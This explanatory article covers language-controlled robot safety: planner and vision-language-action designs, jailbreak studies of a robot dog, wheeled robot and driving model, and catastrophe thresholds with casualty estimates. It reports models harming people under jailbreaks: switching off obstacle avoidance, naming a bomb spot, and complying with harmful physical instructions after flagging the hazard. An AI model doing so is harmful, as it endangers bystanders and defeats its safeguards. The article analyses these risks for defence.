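# Language-controlled robots: catastrophic risk, everyday harm and the access an attack requires

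## What is a language-controlled robot, and what is in dispute?

A language-controlled robot takes instructions in ordinary language and relies on an AI model to choose its actions. Given a sentence such as "bring me the cup", the model has to work out the motions from that sentence and from what the cameras show, whereas an older industrial arm repeats motions that an engineer programmed in advance. Language-controlled robots are a kind of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or car. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) list parcel delivery, security patrols and elder care among the jobs that such systems already do.

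People can also misuse these robots, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a robot turns a written or spoken instruction into movement, because an attacker can interfere at several points in that process.

### How a sentence becomes a movement

Engineers build language-controlled robots in two main ways. In one, a language model makes a plan and calls functions that engineers wrote for the robot. In the other, a trained network turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026), a survey of robot learning, treats roughly this split as the main division in the field.

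Google's *Task orchestration*, a tutorial for its planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2, shows a minimal version of the first design. The programmer gives the model a photograph of a table and a list of two functions. One moves the arm to a pair of coordinates, either high above the table or down at its surface, and the other opens or closes the gripper. To put a blue block in an orange bowl, the model locates both in the picture and produces nine calls: open the gripper, move above the block, go down, close, rise, move above the bowl, go down, open, rise. The model doesn't control the motors directly, because each call is text that an ordinary program carries out before sending back a result. The loop runs until the model stops calling functions or reaches a limit of 15 rounds.

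Fetching a cup takes a longer list, with functions for finding an object, driving and grasping. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper from the group Grid Robotics, follows nearly the same request, for a red cup that someone wants on the dining table. The planner splits the job into four parts: locate, grasp, carry, place. It calls a perception function, and the software around the model records where the cup is and when the camera saw it. Next it calls a grasp function and checks the new image, since a grasp function can report success while the cup is still standing on the shelf. If that happens, the planner looks from another side and tries a different grip. At the end it checks that the table is actually supporting the cup. (The program in Google's tutorial returns "success" after every call, whatever happened, which is fine for a pretend arm and would be a bad idea with a real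 one.)

Some planners write a short program using the same functions instead of calling them one at a time. Either way, if engineers keep the list of functions fixed, the model can command the robot to do only what those functions allow.

A vision-language-action model, the second design, has no such list. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as a conditional probability:

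$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $o_t$ is everything the model receives at time $t$: the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$, and the readings $q_t$ of the robot's joints. The output $A_t$ is a "chunk" of the next $H$ motor commands. The trained network $\pi$ determines how likely each chunk is, given $o_t$.

When a robot is told "bring me the cup", the instruction stays the same while the camera images change. The network receives an image of the cup on the shelf and outputs a short burst of arm movement towards it. The robot carries out the movement, the cameras supply new images, and the network outputs the next burst. The fingers close because fingers closed at about that point in the training examples, so the network does not need to produce the word "grasp".

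*CLIFT* (2026) adapts a Google model to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Each chunk of the model's commands covers 1.6 seconds and contains target angles for the arm and hand joints, a walking velocity and a direction to face. A separate controller converts these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. A model that issued 50 commands a second would need $H = 80$ to fill a 1.6-second chunk.

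The designs differ in how much an outsider can check. A person or a filter can read "move above the bowl" before the arm moves, but would learn little from a column of joint angles. According to Kadam and Parsa, most vision-language-action models also take in only the present moment, so if the cup disappears behind a box, nothing in the input shows where it went.

Many robots now combine the two. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two Google DeepMind models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people, plans, tracks progress and hands the movements to the other, a vision-language-action model. Controlled by this second model, a humanoid can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer vision-language-action model in November 2026.

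Speed is one reason for the layers. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, took 18.56 seconds per call in a test where it issued robot actions directly. The controllers at the bottom of the stack correct the joints every 1 to 20 milliseconds, so the slow model is used to choose what the robot does, and faster software carries out the movement. The slow model may run in a data centre and send its output over a network, though Google also offers a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot without a connection.

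### Why a robot is harder to make safe than a chatbot

A filter can check the text a chatbot produces, and some text, such as working instructions for a weapon, is dangerous whoever reads it. Robot commands are rarely dangerous in every situation. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space but dangerous near a cliff or a person.

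How dangerous an instruction is can depend on the physical situation. "Bring me the cup" is about as harmless as an instruction can be when the cup and the room are empty. If the cup is full of boiling tea and a toddler is on the floor between the shelf and the speaker, the same words, function calls and even joint angles can scald the child.

Context matters for chatbots too, since a question about poisons means something different from a toxicologist than from someone with a grudge. But for a robot, the relevant facts are in the room and change by the second, and the model has only sensor data to go on. Cameras miss objects hidden behind others and do not measure weight or force. A slow planner may also be working from an image that is out of date. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the documentation for the planning model, makes the user responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe.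 That is convenient for Google, but the company also cannot know who is near the robot.

An AI agent that writes software can work on a copy, run tests, and go back to the last saved version if it breaks something. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that the physical world has no such rollback. A robot that burns someone cannot undo the injury. Stopping a robot is not simple either, because a request to cancel a movement doesn't guarantee that the arm has stopped. The robot may also have carried out a command that timed out, so a planner that simply repeats the command may pour the tea twice. Even a successful stop can be dangerous if the robot is holding a hot cup over someone's lap.

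Many robot mistakes are trivial, such as dropping a spoon. Serious ones often cannot be undone, so a check is of little use unless it comes before the robot moves.

### Persuading the model or going around it

Someone who wants a robot to do harm can go through its model or around it.

Developers train many language models to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker who goes through the model uses a jailbreak, an input that makes it carry out a request it was trained to refuse. Like an ordinary instruction, a jailbreak can arrive as speech, typed text or, as Perlo and colleagues note, a scene that someone has arranged in front of the camera. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), the first to jailbreak a commercial robot, argued in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* that defending against jailbreaks will take new filters made for robots, because how harmful a robot's action is depends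 on its context.

The model still runs the robot during a jailbreak, which constrains the attacker. Huang and colleagues stress that a harmful plan must also consist of valid commands that the particular robot can execute. The planner can use only functions that have already been written. Limits on force and speed beneath the model also keep working. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends putting such limits, and a protective stop, outside the model so that safety never depends on the model's judgement alone.

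Some safeguards depend on the planner. According to Parada, the planner in Google's system can trigger safety functions when a person comes too close. A planner that someone has manipulated might not trigger them. If a vision-language-action model works without a planner and outputs only motor commands, it can refuse an instruction only by keeping the robot still.

An intruder goes around the model by taking over the robot's computer, or a network service or account that can give that computer orders, and then sending commands straight to the robot's functions or motors. In the cup example, a persuader has to get the planner to choose a harmful path, whereas an intruder can call the driving function directly, even if the planner is not running. Ordinary computer security helps against this, as do limits that engineers build where an intruder cannot rewrite them, but better refusal training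 does not. The attack does not depend on language either, since an intruder can take over a networked robot that has no language model.

The two routes can overlap, because an intruder who gains a login may use it to send instructions to the model. Still, evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. A buyer who sees a model refuse every harmful request learns nothing about the passwords on the robot's update server, and securing the robot's computer does not make the model harder to persuade.

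### Three questions in one dispute

Researchers agree that someone could misuse a language-controlled robot, but they disagree about what follows from that. Robey and colleagues saw no catastrophic risk yet in 2024. A year later, Perlo and colleagues wrote that the risks of embodied AI require urgent attention from policymakers and that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient. Alexander Robey co-wrote both papers, which suggests the positions are less opposed than they look. Both can be right because the dispute combines three questions that have separate answers.

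Catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event with mass casualties or comparable damage. Whether the worst event would count as catastrophic depends on where a writer sets that threshold. Everyday harm is injury, damage, loss of privacy or unfair treatment that affects one or a few people at a time. A single household robot carrying a cup of hot tea can do everyday harm by scalding someone, but it is hard to see how the tea could cause a catastrophe. The severity of the worst event therefore depends heavily on reach, the number of robots an attacker can control through one successful attack. Reach may be large where robots form a fleet, meaning that they share a model, an update service or a cloud account system. Much of what Perlo and colleagues call urgent, such as surveillance in the home, discrimination and unclear liability, would remain a problem even if no robot ever caused a catastrophe.

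Every attack has an access requirement, which is what the attacker must be able to touch, reach by radio or network, or log in to before the attack can work. Physical access, in the strict sense, means being able to touch the robot. Being within its hearing or radio range is a different kind of access, and confusing the two leads to a miscount of the possible attackers. An access requirement narrows the set of people who could carry out an attack, but it doesn't exclude the owner, who has access from the start. Nor does it by itself limit the damage. Someone who has to stand beside one robot to break in might gain control of many if that robot stores credentials for a fleet.

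How soon a catastrophe could happen depends partly on how long robots can work without human guidance. An attacker has to stay with a robot that needs steering through every step, but can leave one that can finish a long-horizon task, meaning a task with many dependent steps, without such guidance. According to Kadam and Parsa, the field took under four years to go from RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, to models that clean homes absent from their training data. A 2024 judgement about what robots cannot do may therefore be out of date and needs to be checked again. Certification schemes and liability rules can take years to write, so even someone who sees no catastrophic danger today but expects it in five years has a reason to start on them now.

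## Why did the first researchers to jailbreak a commercial robot see no catastrophic risk yet?

In October 2024, Robey and four colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania reported that they could get three language-controlled systems to go along with every harmful task they tried. Near the end of the same paper, they wrote that the technology did not yet pose a truly catastrophic risk. They listed this among their reasons for publishing the attack, which makes it easier to reconcile with their results.

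### Three systems, 35 trials each

The team tested a driving model, a wheeled research robot and a robot dog. The driving model, Dolphins, from the chip company NVIDIA, takes a short traffic video and text and writes an answer about the driving. The wheeled robot was Clearpath Robotics' Jackal, with a planner that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The dog was the Unitree Go2, which cost as little as $3,500 according to *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, first author Robey's account of the work. The dog's voice assistant passed requests to an OpenAI model, most likely the older GPT-3.5.

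The researchers picked seven harmful tasks for each system and tried each one five times. The Dolphins tasks were dangerous manoeuvres, such as driving through a crosswalk full of people. The two robots had the same tasks, which included blocking a fire exit, entering a forbidden area, secretly watching the people in a room and colliding with someone.

Direct requests succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials on Dolphins, 1 of 35 on the Jackal and 3 of 35 on the Go2. All five successes on Dolphins came from one task, ignoring a stop sign. The team's strongest jailbreak succeeded in all 35 trials on each system.

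Success meant something different on each system, though. For Dolphins, writing a plan was enough. In one Jackal trial, the planner only searched its map and named a spot beside a person as the place where a bomb would do the most damage. For the Go2, the team counted a jailbreak only if the dog physically did what they had asked, so its 35 successes are the best evidence about robots' actions rather than their text.

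One Go2 result matters more than the totals. The robot dog's model could switch obstacle avoidance on and off, and the researchers got it to switch it off, after which the dog would walk into anything in its path. A safety limit protects people from a manipulated model only if the model cannot turn the limit off.

The paper's abstract presents the team's attack as the first algorithm designed to jailbreak robots controlled by a language model, and the results as the first to reveal that the risks of jailbreaks extend beyond text. *BadRobot*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, had already described jailbreaks of robots with language models in July 2024. This does not conflict with the paper's narrower claim that the Go2 results were the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot already in use.

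### An argument for publishing

Section 7 of the paper defends the decision to release the results. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Dolphins, the Jackal and the Go2 lack the situational awareness and reasoning to carry out harmful actions without targeted prompting and specific contexts.
2. The attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 require physical access to the robot, which makes them considerably harder for a malicious person to carry out.
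3. Therefore, releasing the results will not lead to imminent catastrophic risks.

The conclusion is about the danger added by publishing the paper, so it is much narrower than a conclusion about robots. Publishing an attack adds danger only if it gives someone knowledge that they lacked and can use. If attackers already know the method, another paper about it adds no danger, even if the technology is very dangerous. A technology could also be harmless today and dangerous in three years, so publishing an attack now might do no immediate harm but still help an attacker later. Citing section 7 as a finding that language-controlled robots are safe from catastrophe overstates its conclusion.

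The researchers also said more broadly that the technology itself poses no truly catastrophic risk yet, but they gave no casualty figure or other threshold for "catastrophic" and did not estimate how many robots one attack could command. The need to be near a robot dog is reassuring about mass casualties only if an attack gives control of just one dog. That assumption was reasonable for the Go2 tests, in which each spoken request went to a single robot, but the argument depends on it and the paper never states it.

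### Did a robot need targeted prompting to do harm?

The premise gives some reason to doubt that a 2024 robot would do serious harm on its own initiative, but little reason to doubt that a person could misuse one, because an attacker will supply the targeted prompting. The experiments had just demonstrated such misuse 105 times.

The results also suggest that the prompting did not have to be very targeted. Two simpler kinds of attack, which needed no specialised software, succeeded in 30 to 35 of the 35 trials on every system. Robey and colleagues themselves asked whether automated attacks were necessary, and suggested that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned" even when nobody is trying to deceive them. This is hard to reconcile with their claim, a few pages later, that the need for targeted prompting is a safeguard. The other half of their premise, that harm depends on specific contexts,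 is more convincing, since pushing a shelf onto someone, for example, requires a shelf near that person.

Limited understanding can also make a robot more dangerous. Hakki Sevil, a roboticist at the University of West Florida who took no part in the work, told Choi in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that language models "lack real understanding of context or consequences". Sevil concluded that sensitive settings need human oversight. Robey's team had made nearly the same observation but found it reassuring. These inferences can both be sound, because a robot that does not understand its surroundings is poor at planning an elaborate crime but can easily cause an accident.

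Experiments from the autumn of 2026 cast more doubt on the premise, because the researchers used little or no deception. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five plainly worded instructions that were harmful in context. One was to put a can on a burner when the can held compressed air. Another would have had the robot stab a baby doll. The models refused 73% of these requests in text. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot through its cameras and grippers, they refused 19%. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the physical robot.

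A model can agree to a task and then fail to complete it, so a refusal rate does not measure how often the robot succeeds. Grover's *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) gives both figures for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of tasks. On the physical robot, the model refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60%. Grover then ran 15 trials across three household tasks of his own, and the model never refused but completed the harm in only four trials.

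In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) found more mixed results. He wrote eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the scene makes an innocent instruction dangerous, such as a request to put away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. Six models chose the hazardous action in 14% of trials when he asked them in chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-6 Astra, stayed at or below 10% throughout.

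So GPT-6 Astra looks reckless in the physical tests and careful in Alt's. Alt gave the models ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour" and made sure that they could discover each danger from labels, records or the scene. In the physical tests, the models had to steer the grippers and work out what they were holding. Difficulty recognising objects cannot be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues also ran simulated trials in which they told the models what every object was, and the refusal rate stayed at 18%. General caution may explain some of the difference, since GPT-6 Astra also left 28% of the harmless tasks in Alt's tests unfinished when it controlled the robot.

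Poor awareness alone does not explain the failures either. In 174 trials where a model complied with the burner instruction, the model never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in its notes, although the same models bring up these dangers when asked in text. In Alt's tests, by contrast, the models flagged the hazard in 73% of the unsafe trials and then acted anyway.

By late 2026, an ordinary sentence could be enough to make some leading models take a harmful action, so the need for "targeted prompting" is no longer much of a barrier. However, the actions in these tests would have hurt one person or a few people, and no experiment tried to sustain an attack or spread it to other robots. The results weaken a premise of the 2024 argument but don't show that its conclusion about catastrophe was wrong.

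### Knowing a system and standing near it

The physical-access premise is easy to misread because the paper also labels its attacks on the three systems "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box". These labels mainly describe what an attacker knows about a system and can inspect, not where the attacker is.

| System | What the attacker knows | How the team gave it instructions | What moved in the tests |
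|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | White box: everything, including the weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Text and recorded video | Nothing |
| Jackal | Gray box: the planner's instructions and the system's design, with no control over sensors or low-level controllers | Typed text | A wheeled robot |
| Go2 | Black box: only how the system responds to requests | Speech, through an iPhone app | A robot dog |

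Being able to give a robot commands does not depend on having access to its model. Someone who has downloaded the model and studied its weights may still have no way to send the robot a command, while a stranger in the same room may only need to speak to it, even without knowing anything about its software. The Go2's model was the least accessible of the three systems, yet a person with the right phone could have given the robot orders.

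Knowledge of how to attack a robot can also spread to people who are nowhere near one. The Go2's maker had kept the standing instructions for the robot dog's model private, but the researchers got the model to reveal them and printed a translation in an appendix, where anyone could read them. The argument in section 7 therefore depends heavily on the premise that an attack requires physical presence. If it does, a reader in another country gains knowledge that they cannot use.

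But "physical access", meaning the ability to touch the robot, was a loose description of what the attacks required, because neither attack involved tampering with a robot. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) stresses that the manipulation in this line of research took only text prompts and no hardware hacking. The researchers did have physical access, since both robots were to hand (they borrowed the Go2 from a colleague's lab). The attacks needed a way to get words to the planner, which was a text interface for the Jackal and a phone app for the Go2. If the Jackal's text interface were on the open internet, the same planner would take instructions from anywhere.

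Robey and colleagues' premise that an attack requires physical access covered only two laboratory setups in 2024, the Jackal and the Go2. Elsewhere in the paper, they predicted that systems like the Jackal's might be vulnerable to attackers who intercept instructions and sensor readings travelling to or from the robot. Such an attacker needs access to the communication link, which may or may not require being near the robot. Later attacks would test how far the premise applied to other robots.

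Dolphins is the exception, since an attacker could run the public model anywhere. It was also the system that could do the least, because no car was attached. The researchers showed it short clips from an existing driving dataset and read the plans it wrote. Some coverage blurred this. Choi wrote that researchers could manipulate self-driving systems into colliding with pedestrians, and Wojcik (2024), in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, the university's announcement, warned that the system could be made to speed through crosswalks. A plan to hit pedestrians is evidence that the model's refusals fail. To learn whether an attacker could cause a crash, someone would have to put the model in a vehicle, find out who can send it text, and see whether the vehicle's other software carries out the plan or brakes.

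### The source of the "not yet" view

The paper supports the broader view that the technology is not yet catastrophic by citing a 2023 work on "many-shot, adversarial, and out-of-distribution jailbreaking" by Ethan Perez, Samuel Bowman, Rishi Bommasani, Miles Brundage and Jared Kaplan. A search for that title found no such work.

The authors probably meant Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, an April 2024 post about a jailbreak for chatbots. Its statement that "we do not think they yet pose truly catastrophic risks" is very close to Robey's wording and also appears in a list of reasons for publishing an attack. Perez, Bowman and Kaplan also co-wrote the research paper behind the post, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024). The match is a fairly safe inference.

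If it is right, the citation adds little support. "They" in Anthropic's sentence refers to the leading language models of early 2024, and the post discusses text, not robots. The sentence is also an unsupported opinion from a company that sells such models. Any case for calling robots "not yet catastrophic" therefore had to rest on the robots' limitations and the access that the attacks required.

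Anthropic also gave the simplicity of its attack as a reason for publishing, since other people would probably discover it soon anyway. That reason would have suited the robot paper well, because it applies however dangerous the technology is, and the success of the simpler attacks on all three systems would have supported it.

### The weight of "yet"

Robey's team italicised "yet" and went on to explain why. Robots were still far from being able to plan and carry out long missions on their own, they wrote, but they were closer than ever, and companies were working towards fully autonomous assistants. The team concluded that researchers should find the weaknesses as early as possible, while there was still time to build defences. They had shared their findings with the manufacturers and leading AI companies before releasing the paper.

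The claim that robots were not catastrophically harmful yet was part of an argument for acting quickly. Robey used it as a heading in his own account, shortly after a passage that called jailbreaks of robots "alarmingly easy" and the need for defences urgent. George Pappas, the senior author, said in the Wojcik announcement that language models were "just not safe enough" to combine with the physical world.

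All five researchers returned to the subject in April 2026 in *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Science Robotics*. By then, AI-powered robots were moving into homes, hospitals and warehouses, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). The researchers recommended explicit rules for the models, safety checks at several stages of the system and training data that teaches robots which actions are unsafe in which situations. They now took it as settled that a model could control a robot, and argued that the open question was whether anyone could make that control reliably safe.

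## What would count as a catastrophe, and how many robots would it take?

Robey and colleagues gave no figure for "catastrophic", so testing their 2024 judgement requires a threshold from another source. Existing thresholds vary widely, with one OpenAI document using about 50 deaths and another using thousands of people dead or gravely injured.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough.

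The incident must also involve a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train, and the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
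- evade the control of its developer or user.

A robot attack could fit the second description. If a frontier model steers a robot into people without human supervision, it is doing something that would be assault if a human did it. The 2024 experiments fit poorly because a person gave each order, which looks like human intervention. Outside estimates also put the training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the models behind the robot dog and the wheeled robot, below $10^{26}$ operations. On those estimates, the law would not count an attack by either robot, however many people it hurt. It also would not count an attack by an intruder who bypasses the model and drives the motors directly, because no frontier model would be controlling the robot.

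SB 53 does not define "single incident" either. If one attacker makes 60 robots injure 60 people in 60 homes on the same evening, a court could count this as one incident or as 60.

OpenAI has two thresholds of its own. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with SB 53 and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Unlike SB 53, it does not count serious injuries toward the 50. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's own policy for the worst risks, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of this policy was on the way. OpenAI was still applying the old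 one on 1 September, when it rated its Astra model in *Path to Astra*.

Neither document has a category for robots. A robot attack could be bad enough to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition, but the capabilities OpenAI tracks under it are biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A hacked fleet would probably come under cybersecurity, where OpenAI mentions attacks on industrial systems. To be tracked, a capability must also make possible something that nobody could do at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Commanding 5,000 vehicles at once might pass that test, but driving one vehicle into a crowd does not. The governance framework comes closer to covering robots, because its "loss of control" category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it. OpenAI describes most of the risk levels in that category as exploratory.

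The fourth text, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is a scientific review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It discusses risk thresholds and loss of control but does not set a number of deaths that would count as a catastrophe. Its scope includes robots because it counts robotics models as general-purpose AI, but none of its eight sections on particular risks is about robots. This may be because robots' abilities are still limited. Using evidence from before December 2025, the review lists useful robotic work in the home among the things that most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot do.

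### A rough casualty count

A simple model turns these thresholds into numbers of robots:

$$E[D] = N \times s \times m \times d$$

$E[D]$ is the expected number of deaths. $N$ is the number of robots an attack gets to, for example through a bad update, and $s$ is the share of them the attacker controls. The attack's reach is $Ns$. $m$ is the chance that a controlled robot meets a person, and $d$ is the chance that the person dies in the encounter.

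The values $s = 0.5$, $m = 0.1$ and $d = 0.01$ are illustrative, not measured. With these values, each robot contributes $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$ expected deaths, so 50 expected deaths take 100,000 robots. If the robot is a car and $d$ rises to 0.2, the contribution is 0.01 and 5,000 cars are enough.

Counting serious injuries as well as deaths lowers both figures. Suppose an encounter kills or seriously injures the person with probability 0.1 for a slow robot and 0.6 for a car, again as illustrative values. The table applies these probabilities to the three numerical thresholds, with "thousands" taken as 2,000 and "more than 50" as 50.

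| Threshold | Slow robots needed | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: 50 deaths or serious injuries | 10,000 | about 1,700 |
| OpenAI's governance framework: 50 deaths | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: 2,000 deaths or grave injuries | 400,000 | about 67,000 |

For the same slow robot, the number needed to cause a catastrophe changes by a factor of 40 depending on which threshold defines one. People who use different thresholds could therefore agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

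The number of robots needed is inversely proportional to each of the other inputs too. If $d$ is 0.001 for a slow robot, killing 50 people takes a million robots. An attacker can also reduce the number needed by choosing when to attack. If every controlled robot is next to someone when the attack begins, $m$ is 1 and the number needed falls from 100,000 to 10,000.

A more serious flaw for vehicles is that the model allows each robot only one victim. In Nice in 2016, one man in a 19-tonne lorry killed 86 people. To allow for that, $m$ has to become the average number of people each controlled robot hits. It can be far above 1 for a heavy vehicle aimed at a crowd, but is unlikely to be for a slow humanoid, since people can walk away from it, shut a door or push it over. The table's estimate of 5,000 cars therefore applies to vehicles that each have one chance collision, and a deliberate attack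 with heavy vehicles could need very few.

### What the body adds and what language adds

The gap between the columns comes from the machines' bodies. A moving object's kinetic energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}Mv^2$, where $M$ is its mass and $v$ its speed. Unitree lists its G1 humanoid at about 35 kg and 2 m/s:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 35 \times 2^2 = 70 \text{ joules}$$

A 2,000 kg car at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, has 196,000 joules of kinetic energy, 2,800 times as much, and is more dangerous to walk in front of.

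Kinetic energy is only a rough guide to danger. A G1 that topples over, with its centre of mass dropping about 60 cm, releases some 200 joules, so it could hurt a small child more by falling on them than by walking into them. A blade needs very little energy to kill. A weak robot can also do harm far beyond the strength of its motors if it can pick up a kettle. A litre of boiling water gives up roughly 264,000 joules as it cools to body temperature, which is more than the car's kinetic energy, although most of that heat would never reach anyone's skin.

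Language control makes robots easier to direct, especially in large numbers, though it doesn't make them heavier or faster. An intruder who took over 10,000 older robots in differently furnished homes would have to steer them one by one or write software that could find people and objects in every one. With language-controlled robots, one instruction might be enough, because each robot's model would adapt it to the room. In the casualty model, language control therefore raises $m$, and it also raises $d$ when the robots can use objects around them.

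A car needs less of this help because it can kill without picking anything up and its own software already detects people, although that software is built to avoid them. Language control therefore makes the most difference to large numbers of physically weak robots and the least to the machines that could most easily kill 50 people.

### How many robots are there?

Public counts of robots go out of date quickly, and many track shipments rather than how many machines are still running. The market-research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025, including about 5,170 from AgiBot and 4,200 from Unitree, the two largest makers. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had about 2,500 cars in service in November 2025. IDC, another research firm, counted about 20 million robot vacuums shipped in 2024 alone, so tens of millions are probably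 in use. All of these numbers are likely to be higher by December 2026, and the number of humanoids may be several times higher.

With the illustrative values above, an attack that reached all 13,000 humanoids would be expected to cause six or seven deaths, or 65 deaths and serious injuries combined. That total would exceed SB 53's casualty threshold, but rival makers do not share one update service, so a single attack is unlikely to reach every robot. An attack that reached all 5,170 of AgiBot's humanoids would be expected to cause 2.6 deaths, or 26 deaths and serious injuries combined.

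On these assumptions, Waymo's 2,500 cars would cause 25 expected deaths, or 75 deaths and serious injuries. A robotaxi fleet already on the road in 2025 was therefore large enough to pass the casualty figure in SB 53, though not the 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance framework. But passengers pick a destination in an app and cannot tell the car in ordinary language how to drive, so the kind of jailbreak used on the robot dog would not work. An attacker would have to break into the fleet's systems, and whether anyone could depends on access requirements that the casualty model leaves out.

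If one attack reached 20 million robot vacuums, one encounter in 20,000 would have to be fatal to produce 50 expected deaths. That rate is conceivable, since a vacuum can trip someone at the top of the stairs, but it is high for a machine that weighs a few kilograms. The attack would also have to work on many competing brands.

### Why robots in a fleet can fail together

Ordinary accidents are largely independent, so one person dropping a pan doesn't make anyone in the next town more likely to drop one. Suppose each of 100,000 robots independently has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on any given day. They would cause one death every ten days on average, or about 36 a year, and the chance of more than 50 deaths on the same day would be practically zero.

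Now suppose the same robots are harmless except that, about once every 500 days, a faulty update makes them kill 50 people at once. The average is still one death every ten days, but accident statistics collected before the first such update would include no deaths.

The variance, a measure of how far the outcome can stray from its average, makes the difference precise. If each robot kills at most one person, with probability $p = s \times m \times d$, then

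$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the fatal failures of any two robots. With $N = 100{,}000$, $p = 0.0005$ and independent failures ($\rho = 0$), the expected number of deaths is 50 and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 7. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 224. The expected number hasn't changed, but most events would now be much milder than 50 deaths and a few would be far worse. An expected toll below a threshold is therefore weak reassurance about a fleet.

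Harmful behavior can be correlated across robots for several reasons, some worse than others. Robots that share a model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, but they may meet that situation on different days. A shared update can give them all the same fault within hours. A shared command service is worse still, because an attacker who controls it can choose what the robots do and when.

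Bengio and colleagues write of AI agents in general that those built on the same base model or tools may fail in correlated ways, although evidence from deployed systems is limited. A clearer precedent comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. A milder case came in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions across the city. Waymo explained that its cars sometimes request confirmation from a shared remote team at dark traffic lights, and that so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

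Engineers can weaken the correlation. Suppose a maker sends each update to 1% of its 100,000 robots and waits a day before sending it to the rest. A faulty update as deadly as the attack in the worked example would then cause 0.5 expected deaths instead of 50, if the maker catches the fault before the wider release. This works well against accidents, but an attacker who controls the update service could skip the waiting period unless the robots themselves enforce it.

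### Fires, chemicals and other routes the model omits

The model covers only direct encounters between a robot and a person. Some ways of causing mass casualties require no such encounter and might take only one robot.

Fire is the most familiar way for a single machine to cause a large loss. In 2019 an electrical fault set a grocery-carrying robot alight in a warehouse of the British retailer Ocado. No attacker was involved, but the fire destroyed the building and cost roughly £100 million, more than a tenth of SB 53's property threshold. The Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people in 2017, began at a fridge-freezer. The death toll depended almost entirely on the building, not on the appliance's capabilities. A robot that can turn on a stove adds another way for a fire to start, though most fires kill nobody.

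Hazardous materials are a similar case. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and safety, gives mixing incompatible cleaning agents as an example of a prohibited action, and notes that preventing it takes different safeguards from preventing a robot from crushing a cup or reaching for an object that has moved. Limiting a robot's force protects people from its arm but not from toxic gas. The gas might injure a family in a home, but an inspection robot at a chemical plant could be near enough hazardous material to endanger a neighbourhood, so the plant's own valves, alarms and interlocks matter more than the robot's size.

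A robot at a substation or water works might cause more than $1 billion in damage through a small physical act, without touching anyone, if one machine there can disable something that many people depend on. Most of the protection also has to come from the site, because a saboteur or a failed component could cause the same damage.

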